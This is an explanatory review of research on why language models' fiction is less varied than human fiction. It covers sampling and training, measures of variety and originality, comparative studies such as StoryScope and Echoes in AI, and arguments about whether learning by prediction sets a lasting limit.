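# Is the creative-writing gap between humans and language models a lasting limit?

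## How a language model writes a story, and what the gap is

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Creative writing is among their most common uses, and their stories are fluent but strikingly alike. Models that can now prove hard theorems still tend to answer the bare prompt "write a story" with a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found a lighthouse in just over half of 20,000 stories written by four models from that spring. Those were the smaller models in their families, but the larger ones had the same habits. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help either. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) compared four model families with step-by-step reasoning on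 and off, and the stock character names appeared at least as often with it on.

Researchers disagree about whether this sameness is a lasting limit of the technology, a side effect of how companies turn models into assistants, or a temporary fault. Those who hold each position trace it to a different step between the request and the finished story, so this section begins with those steps.

### Drawing a story one token at a time

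A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds the token to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A story of 500 words takes well over 500 draws. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, where the upright bar means "given":

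P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Early draws therefore matter a great deal. Once the first line contains the name "Elias", every later probability depends on it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a name as a single decision that propagates through an entire story.

Suppose a story begins "The keeper's name was" and, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three tokens can follow: Elias with probability 0.6, Mara with 0.3 and Tobias with 0.1. Sampling from these numbers as they stand puts Elias in about six stories out of ten. A setting called temperature, written t, changes the odds. The model's raw output for each token i is a score uᵢ, known as a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities like this:

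pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1 the probabilities stay as the model gives them. Any other value has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 means squaring each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.46, gives the first row below. A temperature of 2 means taking square roots before rescaling.

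| Temperature | Elias | Mara | Tobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and its effect depends on how uneven their probabilities were at the start. If the model had given Elias 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, Elias would still come up about 83 times in 100 at temperature 2.

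Random sampling can also make a story worse, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they gave it the opening of a news item about unicorns in the Andes and sampled from the full set of probabilities, it drifted into nonsense about Bolivian cattle and lunch. They attributed this to what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up fairly often. If the tail held just 2 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token story would contain about ten of these tokens, and each would affect the model's later predictions. When they instead searched for the most probable continuation, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Human prose does neither, and its probability under the model jumps up and down from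 token to token.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p at 0.9, Elias and Mara together reach the threshold, so Tobias is dropped and their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. If the temperature were first set to 2, Elias and Mara would together reach only 0.81, so Tobias would stay in the set. The set is larger when more continuations are plausible; for GPT-2 it typically held between one and a thousand tokens. A low temperature or a low p tends to make the text more coherent but less varied.

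Both settings act on one token at a time within a single story. Neither takes into account what the model has written for other people, so a name can be a sensible choice each time and still appear in a great many stories.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. Most companies keep the details private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and the intermediate versions for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Commercial models go through the stages in broadly the same order. Anthropic says its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 went through pretraining and then "substantial post-training", and it pays workers to choose between answers.

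Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts it to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. Averaged over many examples, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so a name that comes next one time in a thousand should get a probability of about 0.001. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion adjustable parameters, trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of this stage.

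A base model continues text and does not reliably carry out requests, so it is awkward to compare with an assistant. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) left out the base version of a small Olmo 3 because it did not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the 32-billion-parameter base model the first part of a human story and letting it continue.

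Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now it trains on example requests paired with good answers. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, used about 2.15 million examples. Other models wrote many of the answers, and the team replaced those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1.

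Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second network called a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to ordinary supervised learning. The pairs can reflect human preference only indirectly. Ettinger and colleagues used about 260,000 pairs for the Instruct model. In many of them, the preferred answer was the one from a large model and the rejected answer was the one from a much smaller model, while GPT-4.1 judged the answers in others.

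The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits tasks with checkable answers. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, a program runs tests. No program can check a story this way. For open-ended chat, the Olmo 3 team had another language model score each reply between 0 and 1 and used the score as the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) treats this approach as a separate kind of reinforcement learning. General chat supplied about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts at this stage.

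### Variety, originality and quality

People who call AI fiction uncreative may mean any of several things. They may find a single story dull, or they may find each story pleasant but notice, after reading fifty, that they are all the same.

Variety, which many papers call diversity, is how much the stories in a set differ from one another. A single story has no variety in this sense, however rich its vocabulary. When a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers although many would be valid, researchers speak of mode collapse. Names give a simple way to put a number on it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues take all the named characters in a set of stories and compute the probability that two of them, picked at random, share a name. If there are N characters and name i occurs cᵢ times, that probability is

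Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

It is zero when every name is different and one when all are the same. But a model could vary every name and still retell one plot. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards differences in genre, style and tone as well as in names. Its definition of the task also requires the stories to be good, since otherwise random text would score best.

The originality of a single story is its distance from what others have already written, or from what a reader would expect, so measuring it requires other works for comparison. *LLM Review* (2026) compares machine-written science fiction with 1,003 classic science-fiction novels, and it scores this novelty separately from the range of words within the text. The result can depend on which works are used for comparison, because a story might be very different from all 1,003 novels but nearly identical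 to one the same model produced an hour earlier.

Quality is readers' judgment of how good a story is, whatever its originality, and it depends on who the readers are. Findings differ across the three properties. *Style over Story* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that models can compete with people on structure and readability but fall short on originality and imagination, and that plots vary less across their stories. Thennal and Hatzel cite studies in which evaluators often preferred leading models' prose to human prose, and show that the models' stories resemble one another more than human stories do.

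In an invented example, a magazine wants stories in which a letter arrives late. It takes ten from a model and one each from ten amateur writers, and a panel marks each story out of ten. The model's stories all get an 8, with clean prose and endings that work. But in all ten, a lonely keeper finds the letter behind a loose brick and forgives a dead brother. The keeper is the only named character, called Elias in eight stories and Mara in two. The amateurs' marks range from 3 to 9 and average 6, but their stories have ten different plots and ten different names.

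The model's stories score higher on quality, 8 to 6, but they are much less varied. The chance that two of its characters picked at random share a name is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64, compared with zero for the amateurs. A reader who sees one story from each pile will probably prefer the model's, but an editor filling an issue can use only one of the model's stories and perhaps three or four of the amateurs'. The marks and names don't show which group is more original. The model's loose brick might be a new idea the first time, and the ten amateur plots might all be old.

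So an improvement on one measure may not carry over to another. Better training could raise the marks for a model's stories from 8 to 9 while all ten stories are still about lighthouse keepers. A higher temperature might vary the characters' names but lower the marks. Something similar happens when people write with a model's help. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* cites earlier studies which found that such help can make each person's text seem more creative while making the group's texts more alike.

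### What "durable" could mean

If users could close the gap by rewording a request, it would hardly count as a limit of the models. Even if they can't, people who call the gap lasting may be making claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that the gap would stay about the same if models had more parameters and more training text but were trained in the same way. Comparing small and large models from one family tests this fairly directly, provided that the developers did not also change the later stages of training.

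A stronger claim is that the gap survives changes to post-training. The way to test this is to start from the same base model and vary the post-training, using different example answers, different preferences or a reward for being unlike other stories. If variety returned without a loss of quality, the base model would already have been capable of it.

The strongest claim covers any system trained by prediction, whatever its size and whatever training follows. No number of failures by particular models can establish it, because the next model might succeed, so it needs an argument from the training objective itself. One success would count heavily against it, but a defender could credit that success to the reinforcement learning that today's assistants go through after pretraining. Any of these claims may also hold for one property and fail for another. For example, quality could rise with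 every generation of models while variety stayed flat or fell.

Views on what causes the gap and whether it will last fall into three broad camps. The first holds that learning to predict text tends to make a model's fiction predictable, and that no later training fully corrects this. The second holds that base models keep much of the range of human writing and that training on human preferences narrows it. The third holds that the gap is temporary or already closed, given the right training, prompts or sampling, and that part of it comes from how people judge fiction.

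## How much more alike model stories are than human stories

Language models' stories resemble one another more than human stories do, even when both answer the same prompts. Several research groups have measured this, using different stories and different measures of similarity. The size of the difference depends a good deal on which human writers they compare with the models.

### Which of two stories is closer to a third?

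Readers find it hard to score how similar two stories are, so Thennal and Hatzel gave judges an easier task. A judge reads a reference story and two others that answer the same prompt, then decides which of the two is closer to the reference. Human judges consider the theme, the course of events and the outcome, and ignore prose style, setting, names and length.

The instructions for these judges include an example. In the reference story, Mara writes to her dead brother Noah about their childhood and her life since, then puts the letter in a drawer with dozens of others. In story A, Margaret writes an anguished letter to Steve, who seems to be a former lover until the sign-off shows that he is her father, who died nineteen years ago. In story B, a young man writes to his friend Sarah, who has severe dementia, and posts the letter although she may not understand it. All three are nostalgic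 letters to someone the writer has lost. The instructions choose B as the closer match, with full confidence, because it shares the reference's plain focus on a childhood bond, while A depends on misdirection and on Margaret's guilt at having tried to replace her father.

The researchers interpret each choice by looking up who wrote the stories. Suppose one Reddit user wrote about Mara, another wrote about Margaret, and a model wrote about Sarah. Choosing B then means that one person's story was closer to a model's than to another person's. If a single model had written about both Mara and Sarah, the same choice would mean that the model's stories resembled each other. When the reference and one of the two candidates come from the same source, that source's self-similarity is the share of comparisons in which its candidate is chosen. If a source's stories were no closer to each other than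 to anyone else's, the figure would be about 50 percent.

The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others write them up. Thennal and Hatzel kept 44 prompts, each with a pair of stories that were 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second author had little time to react to the first. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt. Four were leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, three were mid-sized open models, and three were versions of a small Olmo 3 from successive stages of post-training. Every story served as the reference for every pair of sources, which made 53,240 triplets.

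One person in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 triplets, and the two agreed on 86. For the triplets that people didn't judge, the researchers tried three automatic methods and checked each against the human answers. In the first, GPT-5 read the three stories directly, and its answers matched the human ones 81 percent of the time. In the second, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and the method turned each summary into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and picked the closer one. This matched 82 percent of the time. The third, a small model trained on GPT-5's judgments, matched 77 percent of the time.

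Human stories had a self-similarity of 30.8 percent on the full set, measured with the embedding method. Almost all the leading and mid-sized models scored between 80 and 90 percent, with Kimi K2.5 lower at 73.9 percent. The lowest model score was 62.6 percent, for the small Olmo that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Because this method compares summaries, a shared prose style can't explain much of the result. The pattern largely held when the researchers changed the sampling settings or asked the models for something different.

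The human judgments support the same conclusion, although some groups are tiny. The table leaves out the 36 triplets in which neither candidate had a special link to the reference.

| Author of the reference | The two candidates | Triplets | Judges' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Another human, a model | 11 | The model, 73% |
| Model | A human, the same model | 7 | The same model, 100% |
| Model | A human, another model | 28 | The other model, 91% |
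| Model | The same model, another model | 18 | The same model, 89% |

The first row amounts to 8 of 11 triplets, and coin tosses would give a result at least that high about one time in nine. So the evidence that human stories are further from each other than from a model's story comes mainly from the automatic judges. The third row has more cases and a more lopsided result.

The 30.8 percent figure for human writers also varies with the models they are compared with, even when the human stories stay the same. When GPT-5 judged each group of models separately, counting only its most confident verdicts, human self-similarity was 6.8 percent in the comparison with the leading models, 21.6 percent with the mid-sized models and 50 percent with the small Olmo models.

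One way to explain this is to picture human stories as points scattered around a circle and a model's stories as points close to its centre. Two random points on a circle are further apart than its radius two times out of three, so a human story would usually be closer to the model's story than to another human's, and human self-similarity would be about 33 percent. If the model's stories lay far outside the circle, the human stories would be closer to each other than to the model's. Thennal and Hatzel interpret their results in much this way. They think the leading models write something near the average human story, while the small Olmo models write stories unlike any of the human ones.

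### Plot turns that come back

An example from *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) shows the repetition more concretely than a similarity score can. The researchers gave GPT-4 most of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and sampled 100 continuations. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations had anything like it. In 50 of them the policeman sends the man down the second street on the left, in 18 down the second on the right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

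To measure such echoes, the researchers cut each story into short segments. At each point j in the story, they had the model write 20 alternative continuations from there. GPT-4 then checked how many contained a plot turn like the one in a later segment i, ignoring details such as names. That share is pᵢⱼ, and the segment's score, which they call *Sui Generis*, is a weighted average:

SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ, with j running from 1 to i − 1 and λ = 0.9

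A plot turn that appears in half of the continuations contributes about 0.7, and one that appears in only 1 of 20 contributes 3.0. The weights λʲ shrink as j grows, so an echo counts for more when the model produced it from only the start of the story. In one human story, every resident of an apartment block finds a note under the door that reads "DUCK!" At the end, a woman steps out of a dark flat, and her note reads "Goose." That ending scores 13.82, while a passage in which the neighbours wonder what is going on scores 3.00.

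Xu and colleagues compared human stories with stories from GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 50 Reddit prompts and 50 plot summaries of television episodes. Human stories scored significantly higher than those of either model. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with four people's ratings of how surprising they found 159 segments of Llama 3's stories.

The comparison is lopsided, though, because the researchers checked a model's story against what the same model might have written, but never checked a human story against what other people might have written. They checked it only against what a model might have written. The human scores therefore show that models rarely come up with what a person wrote, but they don't show that people rarely repeat each other.

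To remove part of this problem, Xu and colleagues also scored Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4, so that the story and the alternatives came from different sources, as they do for a human story. The scores rose by only 0.6 on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, while the gap between Llama 3 and people was more than 6. GPT-4 often reproduced another model's plot turns but seldom a person's. Both models are now old, however. Some of the predictability also comes from the prompts, since those that led GPT-4 to write low-scoring stories tended to do the same for human writers (correlation 0.48).

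Mozo Quesada and colleagues incorrectly put the difference in plot diversity between people and models at "7 to 9 times". The number appears to come from a separate measure of pacing in *Echoes in AI*, which tracks how sharply the score falls after a surprising moment. On that measure, models exceed people by 7 to 9 percentage points (for example, 11.3 percent against 3.7 percent), not by 7 to 9 times.

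### What differs in longer stories

A story of 300 words has little room for subplots or flashbacks. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared stories averaging nearly 5,000 words. They took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a collection of digitised books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each one. Five models then wrote stories from these prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models refused to write 24 stories, which left 61,608 including the human originals.

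To describe the stories apart from their wording, the researchers set aside 100 prompts and their 600 stories and had GPT-5.1 outline each story's elements, such as characters, plot and use of time. GPT-5.1 then compared the outlines of the six stories for each prompt and proposed questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, that would distinguish the sources. One question was how often the narrative jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which they called features, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Two people checked 240 of its answers, and their average agreement with it was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

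Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on 257 features, leaving out 47 that depend on prose style, and tested it on 1,377 new prompts. It distinguished human stories from model stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2 percent. The F1 score for human stories combines the share of stories labelled human that are human with the share of human stories the classifier finds. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for model stories, so both groups count equally. A classifier that attributed every story to a model would be right 83 percent of the time on this test, but its macro-F1 would be about 45 percent.

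The classifier's score was the same on human and model stories of matched length, so length does not explain the result. Clichés also explain little of it. After Gemini rewrote the clichéd and overwrought passages in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score on them fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent.

Some of the features that separate the two groups appear below. The figures for models are averages over all five.

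| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Specific reference to another work or author | 47% | 24% |
| Protagonist's choices morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Jumps in time, from 1 to 5 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
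| Flashbacks and flash-forwards, from 1 to 5 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

The typical model story follows a single plot to a tidy ending, and then the narrator explains what it meant. Models describe fear as a tight chest and a cold sweat, where a human author might simply write that the character was afraid. Model and human stories do differ in how they handle time, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Many human stories also share the traits of model stories. The narrator comments on the theme in just over half of human stories, and more than half have no subplots.

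Human and model stories can differ on a feature without the models being less varied. Two randomly chosen model stories have about a 65 percent chance (0.77² + 0.23²) of matching on whether the narrator comments on the theme, compared with about 50 percent for two human stories, so the models are less varied on this feature. But 67 percent of the human stories break the fourth wall, compared with 39 percent of the models', so two human stories are slightly more likely to match on that feature (56 percent against 52). A classifier can use both features equally well to tell the groups apart, so a high macro-F1 is little evidence of how varied either group is.

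To measure spread, Russell and colleagues treated each story's answers as a point in space. They found that human stories lie on average about a fifth further from the human average than a model's stories do from that model's average. They also measured each story's rarity, a form of originality, as its distance from its 25 nearest neighbours among all the sources. The average human story was at the 71st percentile for rarity and the average model story at the 49th.

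The second comparison favours the human stories because the collection holds five model stories for every human one. If the models write alike, their stories sit close together, and a human story would have more distant neighbours even if people varied no more than a model does. The distances from each source's own average avoid this problem and suggest a more moderate difference. Models also wrote 41 of the rarest 1 percent of the test stories. People wrote the other 42, a high share given that they wrote only a sixth of the stories. For about 42 percent of the prompts, a model wrote the rarest of the six versions.

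Two features of the design limit what these numbers can show. The first is the source of the prompts. A model extracted each one from an existing story, so the human authors never saw them. A prompt might keep the premise of a strange story but lose what made it strange, leaving the five models to write from the rest. That could exaggerate how distinctive human stories are. But the prompts gave the models more than ten thousand premises that people had invented. Models might have varied much less if they had chosen their own subjects, so the design could also understate the difference in variety.

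The choice of features also makes human and model fiction look further apart than a neutral list of questions would, because GPT-5.1 searched for questions that would separate the sources. Testing on new prompts does not correct this, though it does guard against differences that arose by chance in the first 600 stories. The 93.2 percent is good evidence that the two groups differ reliably in how they build stories, but it does not measure how different their fiction is overall. The figures in the table apply only to these five models writing from these prompts.

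Measurements on models from later in 2026 are narrower. A November study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that on average a little over a fifth of a model's named characters shared its most common name. The study compared these names with registers of real names, not with human fiction. In the French stories, 16.6 percent of the characters were called Leo, a name that accounts for 0.7 percent of births in the French register. Novelists don't name characters by drawing from a register, and the study left out the largest systems of that autumn.

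### One author or a whole population?

In most of these comparisons, each human story has a different author, while all of a model's stories come from that one model. Ten stories by one novelist would probably resemble each other more than ten stories by ten novelists, but that wouldn't show that novelists are less varied than people in general. This mismatch could account for some of the difference between 30.8 percent and 80 or 90 percent.

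Comparisons across models remove part of the effect of shared authorship. In 28 of the triplets that people judged, the reference came from one model and the candidates from a different model and a human, so neither candidate shared an author with the reference. The judges still chose the other model's story as the closer match 91 percent of the time. In the feature space of Russell and colleagues, even the two models furthest apart on average were closer together than any model was to the human average. Adding more models to the comparison therefore adds much less variety than adding more human authors would. Models learn from overlapping text and sometimes from each other's answers.

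*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compares equal-sized samples of human and model stories. The human texts are Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words from the website AO3, and 2,000 of them served as targets. A target counts as covered if at least one text in another sample falls within a cutoff distance of it in an embedding space. The cutoff is the typical distance from a target to its 15th nearest neighbour among the other targets. A second sample of 2,000 human texts covered 88.5 percent of the targets. Samples of 2,000 stories from five open models, each at two temperatures, covered 46.7 percent on average, and the best covered 55.3 percent.

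Of the model texts, 96.6 percent were close to at least one human text, so the models were writing recognisable fan fiction, but they kept to its more typical forms. Their texts tended to resemble human passages with well-known characters, familiar places and plenty of dialogue, and not those with characters from outside the books or with fragmentary prose. When Yang and colleagues pooled the output of several models, each added model raised coverage by less than the one before, and the total stayed below the coverage of the single human sample.

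The measure captures similarity of plot only roughly. When the researchers and two language models checked pairs that counted as close, they found the events clearly similar in only about a third of them. The models that wrote the stories were also small and fairly old, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Above all, the models and the fans had different tasks. Each model received the same one-line request thousands of times, while the fans chose their own subjects and wrote for their own community. A fan could start from an idea that wasn't in the request, such as a favourite minor character.

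Answers to the same prompt are bound to have something in common, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They re-examined a well-known 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, which found that answers from many models were very similar. That paper compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have an embedding similarity of about 0.11, where 1 is the maximum. But two answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs score above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence.

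The effect persisted under this stricter test, with pairs in the original data passing 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river. But neither team had human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online participants but set it aside because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

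Older collections of stories don't have that problem. The Reddit stories in *Echoes in AI* date from 2018 or earlier, and Books3 dates from 2020. The stories Thennal and Hatzel used run up to 2024, so a few of the later ones might have been written partly or entirely by AI. That would tend to make human stories look more like the models' than they are.

For longer fiction, Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, estimated the influence of the prompt using the models' stories from StoryScope. The method takes two models and compares D_same, the average distance between their stories for one prompt, with D_matched, the average distance when the second model is answering a different but similar prompt:

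(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

The result was 0.41 on average, so two models' stories were 41 percent closer when they answered exactly the same prompt. The figure fell to 0.25 when Sedaghat Payam kept only the prompts with a very close match. The details of a prompt evidently shape a story's structure as well as its subject, and some of the likeness between models comes from following the same instructions. The analysis can't show whether people would converge as much, because the collection has only one human story for each prompt.

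Thennal and Hatzel's design deals with this best, since their human authors and their models all answered the same prompts. Their results and the comparisons across models support the conclusion that a set of model stories varies less than a set of stories by different people, even when several models contribute and everyone starts from the same idea. The size of the difference is uncertain, because each figure depends on the models, the prompts and how similarity is measured.

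These studies don't show whether a model repeats itself more than a single writer would, since none of them asked one person to answer the same prompt twenty times. That experiment would be awkward because the writer would remember their earlier stories and probably try to avoid repeating them, whereas a model normally starts each story with no record of the ones before.

A single author would be the right standard for someone deciding whether a model could replace a particular novelist. The whole population of writers matters more for a magazine or a reading public that might get much of its fiction from a handful of models. It is also the better standard for finding the cause of the gap. Millions of people wrote the pretraining text, so a model that had learned its frequencies perfectly would, at temperature 1, produce stories for a given prompt as varied as those of all the people who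 might have answered it.

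## The view that learning by prediction sets a lasting limit

Some people expect the gap to last because language models learn by predicting text. They think such a model may write competently but won't match the variety or originality of human writers, however large it becomes. Their four main arguments concern probability, planning, intention and the rules of an art form. The arguments are independent, so refuting one wouldn't refute the others.

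### Probable words and improbable stories

The simplest argument is that a predictor favours whatever is probable, while original work is improbable. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, gave it a mathematical form in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*. He scores a piece of writing as its effectiveness multiplied by its novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. "Mat" is an effective way to finish the sentence in the title but surprises nobody, whereas "growling cloud" is surprising but makes no sense. As Dolan (2025) explained in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Cropley assumes that one quantity falls exactly as the other rises. If effectiveness is E, creativity is

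C = E × (1 − E)

which peaks at 0.25, when E is 0.5. Cropley places that score on the boundary between amateur and professional work. A skilled writer can occasionally be both original and effective, he said in a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), but "An LLM never will."

However, the ceiling comes from the assumption rather than from anything particular to machines. The formula doesn't depend on who chose the words, so it would cap a novelist's sentence at 0.25 too. The assumption also fails for good surprises. Few readers of the story about the "DUCK!" notes would predict that the last one reads "Goose", but the word fits perfectly.

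No one can work out how original a story is from the probabilities of its words. If a model chose every token of a 500-token story at a probability of 0.5, its chance of writing exactly that story again would be about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, even if the story were dull. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared how creative annotators found expressions with how rare the word sequences in them were. Annotators were more likely to find rarer expressions creative, but they found only a small minority of the rarest ones creative, and they found some common ones creative.

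A model learns frequencies rather than averages, which counts against another common version of the argument, that a model writes the average of everything it has read. Suppose that writers asked for a story about a late letter split evenly among 1,000 endings. If a perfect predictor wrote the stories at temperature 1, two of its stories would have the same ending one time in 1,000, just as two writers' stories would. Its plots, names and everything else would also be as varied as those in the text it learned from. It would be original as often as people are, though that may not be very often.

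A better version of the argument starts from the errors real models make. Much of language consists of word sequences that are individually rare but common taken together, and training data contains few examples of each. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested how well models estimate the probability of rare sequences. The models gave well-formed sequences too little probability, with a larger shortfall for rarer ones, and tended to give rare ill-formed sequences too much.

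As a made-up example, suppose half of all human stories use one of ten stock plots, equally often, and every other story has a plot of its own. The chance that two human stories share a plot is then 10 × 0.05², or 2.5 percent. If a model gives the unusual plots half the probability they should have and splits the rest equally among the stock plots, each stock plot rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. The chance that two of the model's stories share a plot is then 5.6 percent, more than double the human figure.

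Raising the temperature doesn't fix this kind of error, because it makes bad rare continuations more likely along with good ones. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model's continuations were less varied than its training text. A temperature of about 1.9 raised the overall variety to the right level, but more of the output fell outside the range of the real continuations, and the output scored as less plausible under a separate language model. A correction designed to reach the same variety while changing the model's probabilities as little as possible did much better on both measures. So at least some of the missing variety seems recoverable without a new way of learning.

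This version of the argument can explain why a model would be less varied than the text it learned from. It gives weaker support for a lasting limit, because more data and larger models could keep reducing the error. Some patterns will always be too rare to learn well, but nobody has shown that a model must learn them to write fiction as varied as people's.

### Planning a punchline

The argument from planning is that some writing requires decisions before the first word, and that a model that learns by predicting one token at a time has trouble learning to make them. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* with a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needed it in mind before choosing the shoes and the spies.

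To study this skill on its own, they designed four small tasks that involve no real language. In one, called Sibling Discovery, each parent has several children, and every training example names two children followed by the parent they share. The training data includes no list of families, so the model has to work them out from the examples and then produce new triplets. Its score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of one another, so the score combines originality with variety.

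The easy way to write a triplet is to pick a parent and then two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, that means learning 5,000 links. During training, however, the model predicts the parent after seeing both children, so it can pick the only parent linked to both. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model learns this shortcut quickly, and that training then doesn't teach it to choose the parent in advance. Instead it has to learn which child can follow which, and there are about 250,000 of those pairs.

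Circle Construction is closer to plotting a story. The model has to write a scrambled list of links that form a closed loop when put in the right order. Two lists count as the same if they differ only in their labels, much as a story about Mara would repeat one about Elias if only the name had changed. In the other two tasks, the model has to produce triangles in a network and links that form a line, respectively.

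The researchers then compared ordinary next-token training with methods that make a model predict many tokens together. In one of these, teacherless training, the model predicts the whole answer without seeing the correct earlier tokens, which removes the shortcut. This raised a 2-billion-parameter model's scores on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. A small diffusion model, which starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. The next-token models usually failed by repeating their training examples.

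Another experiment suggests that part of the problem is when randomness is introduced. The researchers put a meaningless random string at the start of each training example, then gave the trained model new strings. It produced varied answers even when the software always took the most probable token. Without the strings, the larger model scored almost nothing at any temperature they tried. They suspect that the string lets a model start from one idea instead of handling many possible ideas at every step, but they say they don't fully understand why it works. The strings also helped models with ordinary next-token training, so that kind of training doesn't rule out the skill.

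Nagarajan and colleagues describe their finding as inefficient use of data, not an impossibility, and they expect the difference to shrink as the training set grows. In summarising news articles, a more realistic task, teacherless training made larger models' summaries only slightly more varied. They did not test reinforcement learning or step-by-step reasoning, but they doubt that writing out a search would find varied ideas efficiently.

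A model can get around this problem in stories by writing an outline first, just as Sibling Discovery becomes easy if the parent comes first. But the outline can still be a conventional one, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the use of stock names.

Changing the method of generation may not restore variety either. *GRAFT* (2026) examined diffusion models of a different design and found that they used too few rare words. Their use of the rarest words did not improve between 105 million and 652 million parameters. When the researchers changed only the rule for picking tokens, GPT-2, a next-token model, went from using none of the rarest words to using 1.27 times the human share. These results concern rare words rather than rare plots, but they make it harder to blame next-token prediction for every loss of variety.

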